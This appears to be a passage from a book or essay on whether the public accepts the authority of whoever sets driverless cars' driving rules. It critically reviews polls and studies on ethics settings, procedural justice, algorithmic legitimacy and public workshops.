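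People may answer differently when asked whether they would ride in a driverless car, whether they like how it drives, and whether the right body decided how it should drive. Marta could ride in one every day and dislike its five-foot passing distance, yet believe that the legislature had the right to require it. Lucy could approve of the distance but refuse to ride and resent that a carmaker chose it. If a survey recorded only who rides, researchers would count Marta as a supporter and Lucy as an opponent without learning whether either accepts the authority of whoever set the distance.

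### A poll of robotics readers

In an early poll in June 2014, the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, put Jason Millar's tunnel problem to readers of a robotics website and asked who should decide. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) gives the results, and a follow-up article, Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), analyses the readers' reasons.

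| Who should decide how the car responds? | Share of readers | Main reasons among their supporters |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger | 44% | Freedom to make life-and-death decisions (55%) |
| Lawmakers | 33% | Fairness and impartiality (30%), democratic legitimacy (27%), uniform rules (27%) |
| The manufacturer or designer | 12% | Technical expertise (63%) |

The readers' reasons closely match the philosophers' arguments from agency, democratic authority and expertise. The percentages should carry much less weight. Only 113 people gave their sex, 93 of them men, and all had chosen to answer a poll on a website about robots. Even if they had been a random sample, passengers' 11-point lead over lawmakers would have had a margin of error of about 16 points. A larger poll of the same kind would have a smaller margin of error but would still be poor evidence of what people who don't read robotics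 websites think.

The question also had every reader imagine being in the car. The child in the tunnel has as much at stake as the passenger, but nobody asked readers to imagine being the child's parent before they said who should decide.

Two months later Patrick Lin, a critic of adjustable ethics settings, used what is evidently the same poll to set out the case for them. In *Here's a Terrible Idea*, Lin (2014) writes that 44% of respondents preferred a "personalized ethics setting" and that only 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide, but he leaves out the 33% who chose lawmakers. The omission makes the passenger's lead look overwhelming, although slightly more readers chose lawmakers or manufacturers than chose the passenger. Choosing "the passenger" also doesn't necessarily mean wanting a setting. One reader pointed out that people could make the moral choice when they choose which company's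 car to buy.

The Robohub poll is probably the source of Bracanović's figure of 64% who would sacrifice a child to save themselves. But the most common reason, given by 32% of those who wanted the car to go straight and hit the child, was that the child was at fault for being there. Only 13% said they liked living and would always put their own lives first. Another 13% feared that people wouldn't buy cars that failed to protect them and that society would be worse off as a result, which is an argument about the public good, though it also favours the passenger.

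### What British and Japanese buyers want

*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports a more careful survey of 186 British participants in spring 2021 and 346 Japanese participants the following winter. The researchers recruited them through websites that pay people for small jobs, so neither group is representative of its country.

The researchers told the participants that driverless cars would cut accidents by 90% or more, and asked them to imagine that in ten years such cars would cost no more than ordinary ones. They first asked how likely people were to buy one, without mentioning how the cars would behave in a crash. Then they described three programs, one that would save the most lives, one that would save the car's occupants and one that would save pedestrians.

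| | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular program for all cars | Save the most lives (55%) | Save pedestrians (55%) |
| Would choose a car that saves its occupants | 23% | 16% |
| The same, if a young relative often rode in the car | 57% | 40% |
| Likely to buy a driverless car, no program mentioned | 74% | 82% |
| Likely to buy if all cars had the same program (best result) | 47% (save occupants) | 60% (save pedestrians) |

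British support for saving occupants more than doubled when people imagined a young relative in the car. When they imagined the relative as a pedestrian, half wanted a car that saves pedestrians. So the Robohub poll might have produced a different result if readers had imagined themselves as the child's parents.

The fall from 74% to 47% looks like strong evidence against a mandatory setting. If driverless cars prevented 90% of the crashes that ordinary cars would have had, and every car was driven the same amount, 74% uptake would prevent about 67% of all crashes, and 47% uptake about 42%. That difference would probably matter far more than how the cars behaved in rare dilemmas. The researchers therefore favour letting buyers choose, at least at first, and suggest that governments could introduce a mandatory setting once driverless cars had largely replaced ordinary ones.

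But the first question didn't mention programs at all. Some people may have lost interest when they learned that a car might have to choose whom to kill, and a personal setting would remind them of that too. A better comparison uses the share of people who would buy at least one of the three cars, which was 77% in Britain and 79% in Japan. Those figures support the researchers' case, although each question assumed that all cars had the same program. Someone who would buy a pedestrian-saving car if all cars were like it might not want one while her neighbours' cars put her at risk to protect their occupants.

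Whatever caused the fall, it doesn't show that people reject a government's right to impose a setting. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't ask about attitudes to regulation. A smoker can buy fewer cigarettes because of a tax and still think parliament was entitled to pass it. Similarly, a British participant might decline to buy a car that always saves pedestrians but accept that a legislature may require that setting. The researchers say that a society needs some kind of democratic process to decide how to value lives.

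### Accepting a decision you dislike

The psychologist Tom Tyler has long studied why people accept decisions that go against them. His answer is procedural justice, the idea that people care about how authorities reach and carry out a decision as well as what they get from it. *Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?* (Tyler, 2007) identifies four things that make a procedure seem fair. People want a chance to state their case before the decision, a neutral decider who applies rules consistently and openly, and polite treatment that respects their rights. They also want to believe that the decider sincerely cares about what is best for them, which an official can show by explaining a decision in a way that addresses their concerns.

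Tyler argues that people's acceptance of a decision depends more on whether the procedure was fair than on whether they won, and that this holds across ethnic and economic groups. He draws on other research and on 1,656 interviews that he and Yuen Huo conducted in Oakland and Los Angeles with similar numbers of white, African-American and Hispanic people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. He also cites a study of adults arrested for drunk driving, in which those who experienced a fairer procedure were more likely to obey the law several years later.

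People who have come to terms with a decision may remember the official as fairer than she was, which could explain part of the connection. The finding about drunk drivers is harder to explain this way because it concerns what people did later, not only what they said.

Tyler's findings suggest that Marta would accept five feet more readily if an official had heard her case for three and explained why the cyclists' safety outweighed it. They also help to explain the anger in Austin. The school district could complain about Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses, but Waymo itself judged the complaint, and a company judging complaints about its own cars doesn't look neutral, however polite its reply.

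The comparison with courts has limits. A driver who gets a ticket meets the officer who wrote it, but a pedestrian never meets the engineer who decided how soon the car should start moving. She also can't tell that a decision has gone against her, because she sees one car and not the policy it follows. Most pedestrians therefore have no procedure whose fairness they can judge. An agency could create one by announcing a proposed waiting time at the crosswalks and holding a hearing nearby.

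### Is an algorithm's decision legitimate?

Tyler's research concerns human officials. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, tested whether fair procedures also help when a company leaves a decision to a computer program. They ran nine surveys, each with 384 to 538 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read 20 to 30 short stories about a program that chose advertisements or songs, removed videos, selected job applicants or decided which insurance claims to pay. After each story, participants moved a slider to show how much they agreed with the statement "This decision is legitimate." The scale ran from −100 to +100, but participants couldn't see the numbers.

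The stories varied at random. The person got the job or the insurance money in some stories but not in others. In some, the program had relied partly on the person's race or on the day of the week. Some surveys also included a safeguard, such as a notice that a computer had made the decision, an outside audit, or a right to appeal to a review board.

| What the story included | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
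|---|---|---|
| No safeguard mentioned | 33 | −4 |
| Right to appeal | 36 | 18 |
| Use of race | −34 | −44 |
| Use of race, with a right to appeal | −25 | −33 |

An appeal made little difference to people's ratings when the outcome was good, but it improved the rating of a bad outcome by 22 points, as we would expect from Tyler's research. Most people would presumably call even a good outcome illegitimate if race was used to reach it, and an appeal did little to change that.

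The 22-point gain probably overstates the effect of the appeal. It seems to come from comparing one survey that mentioned no safeguards with another in which every story mentioned one. Within the second survey, an appeal scored only about 8 points higher than a bare notice, averaged over good and bad outcomes. Some of the 22-point gain may come from mentioning any safeguard, or from differences between the two groups of participants.

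The other safeguards did worse than Martin and Waldman expected. In a survey that mentioned neither outcomes nor race, an audit, an impact assessment and a professional hired to oversee the program all scored slightly lower than the notice. Human oversight did much better in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin's companion study of public decisions such as which potholes to repair and which prisoners to release on parole. Programs with human oversight received an average rating of 9, compared with −4 for programs with a notice and −26 for programs with neither. Decisions made entirely by people averaged −9. Oversight raised ratings most for serious decisions like parole and made no clear difference for pothole repairs.

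The contrast may arise because people trust an overseer less when a company hires her to check its own work. But the studies also covered different decisions, and participants in the public one learned how often the program made mistakes, so the comparison can't establish that this is the reason.

The experiments apply only partly to roads, because none of the stories involved physical danger. A job applicant rejected by a program can appeal and perhaps still get the job, but a review board can't undo a pedestrian's injury. For pedestrians, the useful equivalent of an appeal is a right to challenge the car's waiting time before it hurts anyone. In the study of public decisions, programs that were wrong 10% of the time still got an average rating of 18, but nobody would tolerate a car that misjudged one crosswalk in ten.

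It is also unclear what the slider measured. With no safeguard mentioned, a good outcome scored 37 points higher than a bad one, although the same kind of company had used the same kind of program. The outcome should have mattered much less if participants had been judging only whether the company had the right to decide, so many of them were probably judging partly whether they liked the decision. A survey about cars could separate the two by asking whether the cars should leave cyclists five feet and, separately, whether the carmaker had the right to choose.

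### Fifteen people and a shuttle bus

Surveys like these record first reactions, but a British project called Ethical Roads also brought people together to discuss self-driving vehicles. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, started with an online survey about a self-driving shuttle bus in a city. They recruited most participants through Facebook and analysed 1,502 responses, then held two three-hour workshops in London. Of the 24 people who accepted invitations, 15 came, eight men and seven women, and each received a £50 voucher.

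The workshop organisers gave participants information in stages and asked them to discuss it before stating a view. The exercises covered risky manoeuvres, road safety and data sharing, and participants ranked considerations such as safety, cost and fairness. The organisers also recorded how participants felt about the service at the beginning and end.

Reed and colleagues drew several "ethical red lines", principles that had broad support, from the survey and the workshops. Self-driving vehicles should make roads safer, operate within a clear legal framework, protect all road users equally, and not take risks to save time or money. Operators should share data with bodies such as insurers and the police, provided they do so openly and respect privacy law. People gave cost the lowest priority.

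The agreement weakens when the questions become more specific. On a scale from 0 to 10, survey participants gave an average of 5.2 to the statement that the bus should put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle, and a quarter of them chose the midpoint. They gave an average of 7.0 to the statement that it should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even at some risk to its passengers. Neither answer is fully consistent with protecting everyone equally. Workshop participants strongly suggested that the vehicles must always obey the rules of the road, but survey participants mostly wanted the bus to cross double white lines to avoid a collision.

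The red line about saving time is the hardest to apply. Taken literally, it would require the bus to take any safer detour, whatever the delay. People may have meant only that the bus shouldn't drive aggressively to catch up with its timetable, since the survey question was about pulling out into a smaller gap after a traffic jam. The workshops would have been a good place to ask how much delay they would accept.

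Reed and colleagues want answers like these to feed into an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of how society expects the vehicles to behave. Each area could have its own function, and carmakers could still offer sportier or gentler driving within its limits. In an earlier paper, Reed and his co-authors said that such a function needs democratic legitimacy. They thought this meant that the affected communities must have a say and a government agency must provide oversight, so that people who dislike the result can vote accordingly. This goes further than the voting system built on the Moral Machine's data, because voters could hold someone responsible.

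The project itself, funded by a grant from the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, didn't oblige any regulator or operator to respond to the participants' conclusions. Britain's 2026 draft safety principles overlap with some of the red lines, including safer roads and obedience to traffic law. This overlap is weak evidence that the project influenced the principles, because the Law Commissions' consultations had already found agreement on overall safety.

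Its organisers wanted communities to shape how the vehicles behave, but they also hoped that public engagement would keep new technology from being "scuppered by a minority of vocal opponents". A vocal minority may have a good objection. If the 15 people in London had concluded that their streets didn't need a self-driving bus at all, the organisers would have had to decide which aim mattered more.

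### People who never ride

A survey of passengers is a poor guide to what a city thinks of its driverless taxis. Jennifer Jeffries liked Waymo's more assertive driving as a passenger, while Marc Schreiber described the same change as a pedestrian who was still in the crosswalk when a Waymo began to move. The UK–Japan study asked people to answer mainly as buyers, and the Robohub poll asked them to answer as passengers.

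Suppose a city has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 ride in driverless taxis. Of the riders, 150 believe the company had the right to make its cars more assertive, but only 280 of the other 800 adults agree. A survey sent through the company's app would show 75% support, while support across the whole city is 43%. Even a perfect sample of the city's residents would leave out commuters like Sam, who cross its streets every working day.

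Some people don't ride because they can't afford the fares, live outside the service area or like to walk, not because they oppose the service. Attitudes also vary with age. In the Ethical Roads survey, trust in technology companies to produce safe self-driving buses averaged 6.7 out of 10 among people aged 18 to 24 and 4.1 among those aged 55 to 64, but 5.2 among those aged 75 or older. Reed and colleagues suggest that the oldest people could see how the vehicles might help them stay independent. An older person who badly wants the service may still think that a company shouldn't choose how its vehicles treat pedestrians.

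### When belief and justification come apart

Participants in Martin and Waldman's experiments read a single sentence saying that a person could appeal, but they weren't told how often the review board changed a decision. A company could therefore make a bad outcome look more legitimate by setting up a board that rejects every appeal, as long as nobody found out that it did.

Procedural justice is open to the same abuse. Suppose a city secretly promises a robotaxi company that its cars may keep setting off early at crosswalks, then holds a hearing where officials listen courteously to Sam. Sam may be satisfied and accept the decision, even though he had no influence over it. The hearing would then have made the decision seem more legitimate to him without giving the city any better claim to authority.

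Conversely, an agency might have a clear mandate from the legislature, publish its injury estimates and answer every objection, yet still be widely distrusted because of a false rumour that a carmaker wrote its rule. On Christiano's or Estlund's account, the rumour doesn't cancel the agency's authority. On Raz's account, it could if so many people ignored the agency that its rules no longer helped anyone.

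Governments usually have a practical reason to care about this kind of distrust, because they depend on people to obey most laws without a police officer watching. Software weakens that reason. Once a rule about passing distances is in the code, every car follows it, whatever the public thinks of the people who wrote it. Passengers can stop riding and voters can complain, but a company or an agency needs much less cooperation to impose a rule this way than to impose a speed limit on human drivers. Compliance with a rule in software is therefore poor evidence that people accept it, and whoever writes the rule has less need to win them over.

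Researchers could test whether a belief in legitimacy rests on ignorance by telling people how the decision was really made. They could describe the crosswalk hearing to two random groups of residents and tell only one group about the secret promise. If 70% of the residents who weren't told about the promise thought the city had acted within its rights, but only 25% of those who were told did, most of the apparent support would depend on keeping the promise secret. If support for an agency rose when people learned that the rumour about the carmaker was false, the agency's problem would be poor communication rather than a lack of authority.

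People can be fully informed and still hold a mistaken belief. In the town that voted to let cars pass within two feet of delivery riders, most residents could have known exactly how the vote worked and still thought it was fair. A survey of the town's voters would have found strong support for the council's right to decide, but it would have left out the riders, as the vote did, because they were not among the town's voters.
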